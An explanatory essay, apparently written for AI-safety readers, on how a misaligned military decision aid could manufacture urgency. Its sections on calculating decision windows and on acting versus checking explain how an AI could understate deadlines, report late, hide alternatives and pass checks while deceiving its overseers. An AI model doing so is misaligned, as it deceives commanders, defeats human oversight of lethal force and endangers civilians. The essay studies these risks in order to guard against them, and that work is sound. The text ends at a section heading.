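# Manufactured urgency: how a misaligned military decision aid could win human approval by overstating how little time is left

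## What military decision aids do and what it means to approve their advice

A military decision aid, also called a decision support system, is software that assesses a situation or recommends actions to a commander, who keeps the authority to decide. It sorts intelligence, ranks possible targets, drafts courses of action and estimates how long each would take. The commander's approval is the main safeguard against bad advice, but it works only if the commander can refuse, and a deadline can prevent that. If the software overstates how close a threat is or understates the time left to decide, the commander may approve a strike before anyone has checked whether it makes sense.

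In an invented case, a colonel is on duty at a regional headquarters a little after two in the morning, with authority to order a strike across a border. Her staff's decision aid reports that a missile brigade on the other side is fuelling its launchers to attack an air base. It recommends hitting the launchers with cruise missiles and reports that eleven minutes remain. She can approve, refuse or ask for more information. A lawyer and an intelligence analyst are in the room. The next satellite pass over the launchers is forty minutes away.

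The eleven minutes are the decision window, the time from when the commander hears of the threat until a decision can no longer take effect. The attack itself may be further off, since the cruise missiles need time to fly. How soon the attack will come is called its imminence, which is also a legal condition for using force in self-defence before the enemy has struck. The colonel has measured neither the window nor the imminence, and both estimates come from the software that recommends the strike.

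Now suppose the only intelligence is one image of fuel trucks near the launchers, so a fair summary would be "possible launch, some time today". The message is then a case of manufactured urgency, which is a claim about time that is stronger than the evidence supports and that reduces the scrutiny a proposal receives. Both conditions are necessary. An overstated deadline that led the colonel to wake three more analysts would be a different kind of mistake, because it would increase scrutiny. The definition does not require intent, although the word "manufactured" suggests it, and a claim that meets the definition can still come true by luck.

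### Decision aids in use in late 2026

The colonel is invented, but her software is close to what the US military already uses. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American staffs used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. It ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how the two together helped to generate and prioritise targets. Several people familiar with the operations told CNN that such tools flagged potential targets for commanders far faster than people could have (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

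Retired General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing of Iran in 2025, told an audience that his command had built a system able to handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it again. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. Staffs work in parallel, so this is not the time an officer spent on each target, but it suggests how little time there is for a slow second look. By 11 March 2026 US forces had struck 5,500 targets, according to a command update cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Israel's military also uses AI to detect targets. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) puts the number it detected this way between October 2023 and the end of 2025 in the hundreds of thousands.

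Doctrine is moving the same way. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised text on joint targeting, the procedure the US armed forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished document, and The Straits Times ran its report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. In the document, the Pentagon says that humans currently start each action, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. It also suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to corroborate what staffs have collected, which would be a weak check if the same software had made the original claim. Commanders stay responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing"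 in their area, so the colonel would be accountable for the eleven-minute figure even though she did not help calculate it.

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a project called Agent Network. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the project is meant to "compress the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options for commanders". MeriTalk, a trade publication, lists operational planning and predictive targeting among the tasks of the network's human-supervised AI agents. According to MyChesCo's *Pentagon Expands AI Targeting Tools Under New Acceleration Push*, the department expects options within seconds and stresses that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. A month later, the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration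 to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) described COA-GPT, an experimental planner that its designers hope will cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

A good argument for this speed is that it can give the colonel more time to think. If software turns a satellite image into a set of options in ten seconds, where a staff needed half an hour, she gains nearly half an hour. The people who design the procedure decide whether she keeps that time or whether it is used to strike sooner. The April doctrine describes AI as increasing "the tempo of operations", which sounds more like striking sooner.

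### The overdue revision of the autonomy policy

The main US policy on human judgement in the use of force is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas notes that "appropriate" is open to interpretation. A weapon with enough autonomy needs a senior review before the military can field it, but the deputy secretary may waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

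President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. No revised directive had come to light by early December. On 2 December Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported target dates for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotics but did not mention a new directive. One may exist unpublished; the targeting doctrine stayed out of the news for about two months after its approval. For now the 2023 text is the latest public version, and what the new one will require is unknown. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks of any revision that shortened testing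 or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

Even a strict revision of the directive might not cover the software the colonel uses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive applies to weapons and leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the omission to a presumption that such tools preserve human judgement because they only inform the use of force. They propose extending the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and a careful human review of every such target at each stage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that software linking detection to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. International rules do not fill the gap either. Talks in Geneva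 in November 2026 were about autonomous weapons, and Mother Jones reports that they ended with no binding agreement and two more years of drafting ahead.

### What approval has to include

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," in testimony that Lyngaas quotes. This describes the colonel's authority exactly, since no missile launches unless she orders it. But she can have full authority and still have no grounds for deciding whether to fire. Rubber-stamp approval is approval given without the time, information or alternatives needed to refuse on good grounds, even though a human is in the loop throughout.

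To reject the strike on good grounds, the colonel would have needed to know which sensor picked up the fuelling and how old the image was. She would also have needed another option to compare with the strike, such as moving aircraft off the threatened base, and enough time to hear the answers. The decision aid affects all of these. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from INSS at the National Defense University, argues that AI systems on military networks now determine which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach the commander. If the screen shows only a strike option and a figure of eleven minutes, the colonel can only choose between doing what the software recommends and doing nothing.

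Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate how a claim about time can change a decision to strike. An analyst selects a target from a ranked list, and the software pairs it with munitions chosen to spare civilians. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already on station, and the revised plan has a bigger blast radius, so the officers must weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to bystanders. In this example the intelligence is sound and the procedure works. If the target were not about to move, the officers would make the same trade, with the same care and with the lawyer present, but they would accept a more dangerous weapon for no benefit. They would have followed every step, but the false premise would have entered before they began weighing the risks.

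A further worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst where operations move fast and the software combines several analytical steps into a single recommendation, as in the colonel's case. Witnesses similarly argued to Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

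### Honest error, learned habit and deception

A deadline can be false for different reasons. The simplest is an honest mistake. For example, the image of the fuel trucks may be six hours old and carry the wrong time stamp, or an engineer may have entered the fuelling time for another type of missile. The software is doing what its commanders want but gets the answer wrong. Such an error counts as manufactured urgency only when the software claims more urgency than its evidence supports, as it does when it misreads good evidence. If an enemy feeds the sensors convincing false signals, the evidence does support eleven minutes, so the claim is false but not overstated.

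A habit learned in training is a kind of misalignment. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its commanders intend, whether because of a design fault, training or drift. The developers might have tuned the colonel's software by rewarding recommendations that commanders adopted. If commanders in the exercises adopted urgent recommendations more readily than calm ones, the tuning would have strengthened whatever produced short deadlines. The developers would not have asked for this, and the software would not need anything like a plan. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call the broader fault specification gaming, in which overseers reward a subtly wrong objective. Their example is a system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

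Deliberate deception is a more worrying kind of misalignment. The software estimates that several hours remain but displays eleven minutes, because a strike serves some goal it acquired in training and people would question the longer figure. Most of the evidence on whether present or near-future models would do this comes from laboratories. Deliberate deception needs separate treatment because the remedies differ. Better data corrects an honest error, and retraining may correct a habit if testers notice it. But a system that deceives in pursuit of a goal has a reason to give accurate deadlines whenever somebody is likely to check, so it could pass the tests that would expose a habit.

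The colonel cannot tell these cases apart. In each one her screen shows the same brigade, the same recommendation and the same eleven minutes, as it would if the threat were real and the figure exact. The difference lies in a wrong time stamp, the way developers tuned a model, or a computation inside it, none of which she can see. Investigators could check some of this. If they corrected the data and ran the estimate again, an error caused by bad data should disappear, while a habit should persist. They could also compare several hundred past deadlines with what happened. A habit would make the estimates too short on the whole, whereas ordinary errors should fall on both sides unless they share a cause. Each of these checks takes far longer than eleven minutes. Asking the software to justify its figure is quicker, but the answer would come from the same software whose estimate is in doubt.

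No public evidence shows that a deployed military system has manufactured urgency for any of these reasons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the technical failures they list come from experiments, and they name no case from the field. The worst known targeting error of the Iran war was the strike on an elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children dead, and Bloomberg estimated 120. Lyngaas found it unclear whether AI contributed to the error, and his sources seem to suspect bad target information rather than a false deadline.

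A strike that destroys the launchers also destroys the best evidence of when they would have fired, so it can be hard to tell afterwards whether a deadline was false. To find a pattern of false deadlines, someone would have to keep the records and review them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division meant to oversee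 responsible use had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that its officials thought it unlikely they would fill the rest.

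## Rules that ask for less checking when time is short

The eleven-minute deadline would also affect how much checking the rules require of the colonel. If she had a day, her staff would normally build a file on the launchers, ask lawyers to review the strike and perhaps send the proposal to a more senior commander. With eleven minutes, they would use a shorter procedure, and she might approve the strike alone. Armed forces have good reasons for such rules, since a full review is no use if it ends after the enemy's missiles have landed. But the choice of procedure depends on an estimate of the time left. If the decision aid supplies that estimate, it influences how closely people will examine its own recommendation.

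### Self-defence and the word "imminent"

The best-known legal version of this problem comes from the destruction of an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, in 1837. Britain was facing a rebellion in Canada, and the *Caroline* was carrying men and munitions to rebels on an island in the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December, British-Canadian forces crossed to the American shore, set the steamer on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American citizen died. Britain pleaded self-defence, and in April 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said it would have to prove that the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

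Webster repeated the formula in July 1842 in a letter to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton. In the rest of the passage, which Green quotes in *Docking the Caroline*, Webster said Britain had to show that warning the people on board would have been useless, that seizing the vessel would not have been enough, and "that daylight could not be waited for". Ashburton replied the next day that he agreed with the principles and thought the raid had met them. Lawyers now usually read three conditions into the formula, which *The Merits of the Case* lists as necessity, proportionality and imminence, but they still disagree about whether the raid satisfied them.

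Webster meant to make such attacks hard to justify, but his wording makes the lack of time to think part of the justification. A government that had eleven minutes to decide has a stronger case under his formula than one that attacked after a day of calm discussion. For the colonel, the equivalent of waiting for daylight is waiting for the satellite pass forty minutes away. Her only reason not to wait is the figure on her screen, so the software that recommends the strike also supplies much of the legal argument for it.

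The formula puts the burden of proof on whoever used force, but that proof comes later (more than four years later in the *Caroline* case). It is also unclear what happens if the colonel believed a false deadline in good faith. Lawyers call this putative self-defence, in which a state honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) write in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that legal scholars have explored it little and mostly in connection with cyberattacks, and that it is more troubling where AI interprets nuclear warnings, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

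The formula's legal standing is also in doubt, although many international lawyers treat it as the origin of the modern law of self-defence. Green raises several objections. The most damaging is that Webster asked for more than governments of his time accepted. Britain had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 to forestall a supposed threat from Napoleon, and the United States had occupied Spanish territory in 1817 and called it self-defence. *The Law of the Day* describes the older standards as "far larger and much murkier" than Webster's. It is also hard to see how letters between two governments could bind all the others. Green concludes that the formula is not itself current customary law (the law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding) but remains a very useful tool for understanding that law.

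Later readings of "imminent" have been looser. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued that the idea had to be adapted to terrorists and states with weapons of mass destruction, who might attack without first massing an army on a border. A 2011 US Justice Department paper on killing al-Qaeda leaders went further, arguing that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence that a specific attack would come in the immediate future. Another reading depends on how long the defender can still act instead of how soon the attack will come. Most of the international lawyers who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of the law on cyber operations, accepted that a state may act once an attacker is clearly committed and the state would lose its last chance to defend itself effectively if it waited.

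There is a real argument for this last reading, since a fuelled missile can leave its launcher before anyone can respond. But it makes the decision window part of the legal test. If the colonel's last chance to stop a committed attacker really does expire in eleven minutes, she may act even when the attack is hours away. An understated window could therefore make an unlawful strike look lawful. The Justice Department's reading has a different weakness, which is that it requires so little proof of timing that software would hardly need to invent a deadline to satisfy it.

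Critics object that such readings blur the line between pre-emptive force, used against an attack about to begin, and preventive force, used against one that may come some day. Most scholars regard preventive war as a form of aggression. It also matters who decides whether a threat is imminent. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) discussed two generals, the serving head of US Strategic Command and a former head, who had said publicly that officers could refuse an illegal nuclear order. He complained that they didn't explain what would make an order illegal and seemed ready to defer to the president on whether a threat was imminent. If the president relied on a decision aid for that judgment, the legal check would depend on the software's estimate.

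### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Once a war is under way, most strikes depend on how the staff processes a target rather than on whether an attack is imminent. The 2013 edition of US joint doctrine separates deliberate targeting, the normal planning cycle, from dynamic targeting, which is for targets that are found too late or appear too briefly for that cycle.

In deliberate targeting, analysts study a target in advance and check it against other intelligence and lists of protected sites. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, lawyers review the plan, and the commander approves it, often days before an aircraft takes off. In dynamic targeting, a team in an operations centre works through six steps that the doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The team has the same legal duties and must still identify the target, consider civilians and take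 legal advice where it can. But with less time, an analyst who might have watched a building for two days may get only a few minutes of video, and a lawyer may have to give an opinion aloud instead of in writing.

Authority often moves down the chain of command as well. A commander can delegate in advance the power to approve fleeting targets, for example to a senior officer in the operations centre, within limits such as a ceiling on expected civilian deaths. These limits vary between operations and are often secret. A report that a target is about to move can therefore change both the procedure and who decides. In the example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, such a report led officers to accept a weapon with a larger blast radius. If the report had been false, it could also have taken the decision away from the people with the most time to question it.

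Nuclear planning has a similar division. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle describes how military lawyers help draft the strike options that travel with the president in a briefcase. Planners at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear operations, can also write a new option during a crisis, but lawyers and planning teams then give it an expedited review. According to Blair, a prepared option takes minutes to execute, while a new one could take hours or days. A short deadline thus reduces the president's choices as well as the review, because a new option would arrive too late.

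### From missile warning to launch order

Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. The US military added this option to its nuclear war plan in October 1979, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research organisation. At first the option covered only Minuteman missiles, which sit in underground silos at locations an enemy knows.

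Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. He later became one of the best-informed critics of the system and co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. The table follows the timeline for a Russian missile attack in his paper *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
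| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and makes a recommendation |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles and the teams confirm the attack |
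| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves his identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The silo missiles launch |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

The president has at most seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the order. The radar confirmation arrives during those minutes and may leave him only two to consider it. The last US missiles leave their silos as the first warheads arrive, so there is no spare time at the end. Blair wrote in his earlier article that in some high-threat situations the briefing may be cut to 30 seconds and the president may have to decide in six minutes or less.

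The procedure is secret, and some former officials dispute parts of Blair's account. Blair thought the head of Strategic Command might simply call the president's mobile phone. General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that the notification is formal. Kehler described officers bringing in increasingly senior people before the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once. Knight-Boyle also cites expert estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, so the dispute makes little difference to the deadline.

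A president could also order a nuclear strike without any warning of attack. He would have the same authority, and the later steps, from the code to the launch order, would not change. But Kehler expects that the command centre would take time to ask questions and assemble advisers, because nothing would force it to hurry. He said that in his old post he would have begun by asking his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. When the military has woken the president to report incoming missiles, the reason for his call already seems clear. Officers would therefore ask fewer questions just when a mistaken warning could do the most harm.

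### Pressure without a lie

General Lee Butler commanded the US strategic nuclear forces near the end of the Cold War. In a book published in 1998, he told the writer Jonathan Schell that the official policy was to be able to absorb the first wave of an attack and then respond, but that the people who ran operations never accepted it. He said the system they built was, in practice, "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

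Blair (2014) quotes the statement in *MAD Fiction* and explains how the planners did this. They made early launch so essential to destroying the most important Soviet targets that a president who waited could no longer carry out the plan. Insiders call this pressure "jamming" the president. Blair compared the procedure to a script that everyone involved expects to end in an immediate order to retaliate. He said that nuclear exercises still worked this way in 2018, although President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launching on warning and to find more time for the decision.

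"Invariably" may be too strong, because no president has had to make this decision during a real nuclear attack and nobody knows how often one would give in to the pressure. A president could also wait until the missiles land before deciding. Butler's evidence is still important because he was criticising a system he had helped to operate when he ran these forces.

In Butler's account, the pressure comes from choices other people made years earlier about where to put the missiles, which targets to give them and what the staff should rehearse. It doesn't depend on anyone lying. The radar crews can report exactly what they see, and the general who briefs the president can give the correct flight time and list every option. A misaligned decision aid working inside such a process might need to exaggerate very little, because everyone already expects the answer to be yes.

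But the process makes it easy to confuse the claim that the president must decide within about six minutes or lose the missiles in their silos with the claim that he must decide in that time or lose the ability to retaliate. The first may be accurate if a real attack is heading for the silos, and an accurate deadline is not manufactured urgency, however much pressure it creates. The second conflicts with Blair's own timeline, in which US submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. An adviser who made the second claim when the evidence supported only the first would be manufacturing urgency, perhaps without noticing.

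The second claim could still be true in some attacks, since an enemy might kill the president or cut his communications before he could order anything. A 1981 Pentagon study, described by the National Security Archive, included a scenario in which Soviet submarines fired missiles and attacks on US command systems began 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedure would have let the US assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time. A president with six minutes could not easily tell which kind of attack he was facing.

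### The official case for keeping the option

US officials have defended launch under attack mainly as a deterrent. A Soviet attack on US missile silos would achieve little if the missiles had already been launched when the warheads arrived. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that this possibility would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" idea, and as President Carter's defense secretary he supported including the option in the war plan. Pentagon analysts wrote in 1978 that a credible ability to launch under attack might create great uncertainty among Soviet leaders. President Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch under attack, but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do.

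Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, pointed out in the early 1970s that fast warning would also give a president an alternative to absorbing an attack and responding with whatever survived. Even Blair, who wanted to abolish the silo missiles, saw two virtues in the launch procedure. It keeps the decision with an elected civilian and lets him respond before an attack destroys vulnerable forces and communications.

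The deterrence argument is reasonable, but it depends on what an enemy believes before attacking and does not require the president to hurry once a warning has come in. The 1978 study came close to this view. It accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The following year William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, recommended cancelling the option. He thought the warning systems were not good enough, and noted that many of the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

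It may be difficult to keep the deterrent without the pressure. An enemy will believe in a rapid launch only if staffs and crews can carry one out, so they must practise it. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. People who have rehearsed one response that often will probably expect it in a real alert.

### Where the shortage of time comes from

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear warning, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. They say induced scarcity arises when superiors press people to make decisions at the pace of AI, and their example is the Israeli military's review of targets in Gaza.

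The evidence for the Gaza case comes from anonymous Israeli sources who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call in 2023 and 2024. One source said that software had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. A team of specialists still had to approve or reject the targets. One source complained that there was no time to examine a target deeply and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another usually spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, just long enough to check that the target was male. According to the same reporting, the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

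Amoroso and colleagues call this use of the software alleged. If the accounts are accurate, the volume of recommendations and the demands of superiors set the 20-second pace. The sources do not accuse the software of misstating a deadline. So a decision aid can leave people without time to check its work by producing more than they can read, even if it makes no claim about time. This is different from manufactured urgency, but it can lead to the same rubber-stamp approval.

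The nuclear deadline depends less on physics than the word "inherent" suggests. Physics sets the flight time, which Blair put at about 30 minutes from the other side of the planet and 15 from a submarine closer by, but people decided most of the rest. In his timeline, ten minutes pass before the president has heard the briefing, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes another ten. The military could shorten some of those steps. The need to finish launching before the warheads land comes partly from a decision to keep missiles in silos that an enemy can find, and partly from the weakness of the command system.

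Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster warning from AI would leave more time to decide. Even a very accurate system could make a rare mistake, and because that mistake might start a nuclear war, people would have to check every alarm. They expect the checking to use up some or all of the time saved, particularly when nobody can easily see how the software reached its conclusion. This weakens the argument that fast software gives the colonel more time to think. If it saves her half an hour but she needs twenty minutes to check its work, she gains only ten minutes.

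Her eleven-minute window also has several sources. Physics fixes the flight time of the cruise missiles she has. The time to pass on her order and prepare the launch depends on procedure, and the decision aid estimates when the enemy brigade will fire. The screen shows only the total, so she cannot tell whether a longer window would require different missiles, a faster staff or just a more honest estimate.

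## How a decision window is calculated and how it can be made to look shorter

The eleven minutes on the colonel's screen come from a subtraction with four inputs:

*decision window = expected time of attack − time to carry out the response − time to transmit and authenticate the order − moment the commander hears of the threat*

Suppose the decision aid expects the brigade to fire at 3:00. The cruise missiles take 33 minutes, eight to prepare and 25 to fly, and the launch crew needs six minutes to receive and authenticate the order. The colonel must therefore decide by 2:21 to stop the attack. She hears of the threat at 2:10, so she has eleven minutes. The satellite will pass over the launchers at 2:50, ten minutes before the expected attack but 29 minutes after her deadline.

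By the same subtraction, Blair's timeline leaves a president seven minutes to decide during a missile attack. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, gives the president two or three minutes at best for much the same attack. Estimates of the inputs differ too. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive, put the time from a president's decision to Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. Blair allows ten for the order and the launch, so RAND's figure would give the president about three more minutes. RAND and Blair may have started and stopped the clock at different points.

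The window is a small difference between larger numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can change it a lot. There are 50 minutes between 2:10 and 3:00, so if the attack estimate is 10% too short, the colonel loses five minutes, almost half her time. If the software also overstates the response and the order by 10% each, she has two minutes left. A careful engineer might have a good reason for each of these margins, but together they would make the decision look far more urgent than the evidence supports.

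### How each input can shorten the window

The attack estimate is probably the easiest input to distort, because it usually has the weakest evidence. The colonel's evidence supports a launch at some time today, but the software could display the earliest time the brigade could fire as the expected time. Planning for the worst case is sensible when the precaution has little downside, such as waking another analyst, but the worst case is not a forecast of when the attack will come. A single figure also hides how uncertain the estimate is. If the attack could come up to 20 minutes before or after 3:00, the window could be as long as 31 minutes or could already have closed.

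A long estimate for the response also makes the window look shorter. The software might use the time for the slowest launch unit, or for a strike on every launcher when hitting the fuel trucks would be enough. It might also add up the times for steps that people could do at the same time. If the crew began preparing the missiles while the colonel was still deciding, the eight minutes of preparation would not be subtracted from her time, and she would have nineteen minutes instead of eleven.

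In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to the usual picture of a nuclear decision as a straight line from warning to options to launch. They say that leaders can spend much of the available time going back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, and that an order to fire is possible but not the default.

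Staffs rehearse sending the order, so there is less room for error in estimating how long it takes, but the software could still use the figure for a damaged network when the network is working normally.

Late reporting is harder to spot because every figure on the screen can be correct. Suppose the software detected the fuel trucks at 1:50 but held the alert until it had a complete strike plan. At 2:10 the colonel reads that she has 11 minutes, which is correct, but she would have had 31 if the software had alerted her at 1:50. The delay reduces scrutiny in the same way as manufactured urgency, though strictly speaking it isn't an example of it, because the claim about time is true. Some delay can also be justified, because an early alert rests on weaker evidence and a staff woken every night by weak alerts may start to ignore them.

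### Options missing from the screen

Chambers and colleagues define a constrained time window as a situation in which the United States "may perceive a window of opportunity" to use nuclear weapons for some objective before its position worsens or an option disappears. A window therefore applies to a particular action and goal. The colonel's eleven minutes apply only to the cruise missile strike. If her goal is to save the aircraft on the threatened base, and they need 20 minutes to get away after a two-minute phone call, she has 28 minutes, until 2:38, to order them to leave. If the screen shows only the strike's deadline, it looks like the deadline for any action.

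Nuclear forces differ in the same way. Chambers and colleagues point out that commanders can move bombers if they have enough warning and submarines at sea can protect themselves, but nobody can move a missile silo. They also say that a president can always keep gathering information or choose another course, although waiting may sometimes leave the country worse off.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides most of economists' theoretical work on advice between models in which advisers can withhold information but not lie and cheap-talk models, in which they can misstate it. If the colonel knows that the software has data on the air base, she can ask why it has produced a strike plan but no plan for the aircraft. She can't detect an invented deadline this way, because nothing is missing.

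### Acting now or checking first

To see what a false deadline does to a decision, take a simpler case than the colonel's, in which a strike takes effect as soon as the commander orders it. She can strike now, or she can spend *t* minutes on a perfect check and strike only if the threat is real. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *F* the cost of a mistaken strike and *M* the cost of an unanswered attack. If the threat is real, the attack comes after *T* minutes on average and is equally likely in any minute, however long she has already waited. Mathematicians call this an exponential distribution, and it makes the chance of an attack during the check 1 − e^(−t/T). The expected costs are:

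- acting now: (1 − p)F
- checking first: p(1 − e^(−t/T))M

Acting now leads to a loss only if the threat is false, while checking leads to a loss only if the threat is real and the attack comes before the check ends. The table uses the illustrative values p = 0.6, F = 100, M = 200 and t = 20 minutes. The losses have no particular unit, and other values would give other results.

| Average time to attack (T) | Cost of acting now | Cost of checking first | Cheaper choice |
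|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 40 | 18 | Check |
| 60 minutes | 40 | 34 | Check |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 58 | Act |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 76 | Act |

Striking has the lower expected loss only if less than about 49 minutes remain. If the evidence supports 120 minutes and the software claims 20, a commander who weighs the losses correctly will strike, and her expected loss will be 40 instead of the 18 she would have faced by waiting. The software doesn't have to exaggerate the evidence for the threat itself. *p* stays at 0.6, so in four cases out of ten she would be striking a force that was not about to attack.

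Only the ratio of *t* to *T* affects the answer, so the software could get the same result by overstating how long a check takes. With *T* correctly reported as 120 minutes, acting without a check appears to carry the smaller loss once the check seems to need about 49 minutes. A fast check gives some protection. If it took five minutes, the loss from checking would be about 27 even at the claimed *T* of 20 minutes, and the false deadline would not make acting without a check look better.

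A short deadline doesn't always justify a strike. With these values, checking is never worse than acting if *p* is one third or less, however soon the attack might come. At *p* = 0.8, acting looks better whenever *T* is below about 150 minutes. A false claim about time is therefore most effective when the evidence for the threat is already fairly strong.

The software can change the commander's decision even if she thinks its claim is probably wrong. Suppose she thinks *T* is either 20 minutes, as the software reports, or 120. Checking first would add about 36 to her loss if the claim is true, and striking without checking would add about 22 if it is false. She should therefore strike if she thinks the claim has more than about a 38% chance of being right.

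Real checks also make mistakes. If the check misses one real threat in ten and confirms one false alarm in five, the expected loss from checking is about 37 at *T* = 120, only slightly less than from acting. Checking then becomes the better choice above about 98 minutes instead of 49. If the check missed three real threats in ten, it would not be worth waiting for at any value of *T*. If it relied on the same bad data as the software, it might confirm every false alarm, and she would lose time without avoiding any mistaken strikes.

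Interim options change the result by reducing *M*. If the commander could halve the damage from an attack by moving aircraft at once, the expected loss with a perfect check would be about 38 at the claimed *T* of 20, slightly less than the 40 for acting. The false deadline would then change her choice only if the aircraft option stayed off the screen.

Chambers and colleagues apply similar reasoning to silo missiles. They say the pressure to launch depends on how much the country needs the missiles under attack. If an enemy targeted only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, along with the bombers and submarines, so the president would have little reason to hurry. They recognise both errors, striking on bad information and failing to strike in time. They consider a massive American launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely, partly because officers identified every past false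 warning before it reached a presidential decision. They worry more about leaders who misread events during a war.

### A range of times and a fixed time

The colonel's order and the missiles' flight take 39 minutes in all, and this delay changes the calculation. If the attack came after 20 minutes on average, with the same chance of coming in each minute until it did, there would be about an 86% chance that it came before her missiles arrived. Striking at once would then achieve little. With the same losses as before, a perfect 20-minute check would be her better choice whatever average time the software claimed.

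Her eleven-minute window is persuasive because the software gives 3:00 as the time the brigade will fire. If the threat were real and that time certain, a strike ordered by 2:21 would always arrive in time, and one ordered after a 20-minute check would always be too late. The loss would then be 120 for checking and 40 for acting. But one image of fuel trucks isn't enough evidence to predict a firing time. The software can manufacture urgency just by replacing "some time today" with an exact time.

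The decision aid also can't exaggerate without limit. If it showed the attack as 30 minutes away, the colonel could see that her missiles would arrive too late to prevent it, so the most effective false deadline leaves her just enough time to approve.

### Advice from someone who wants haste

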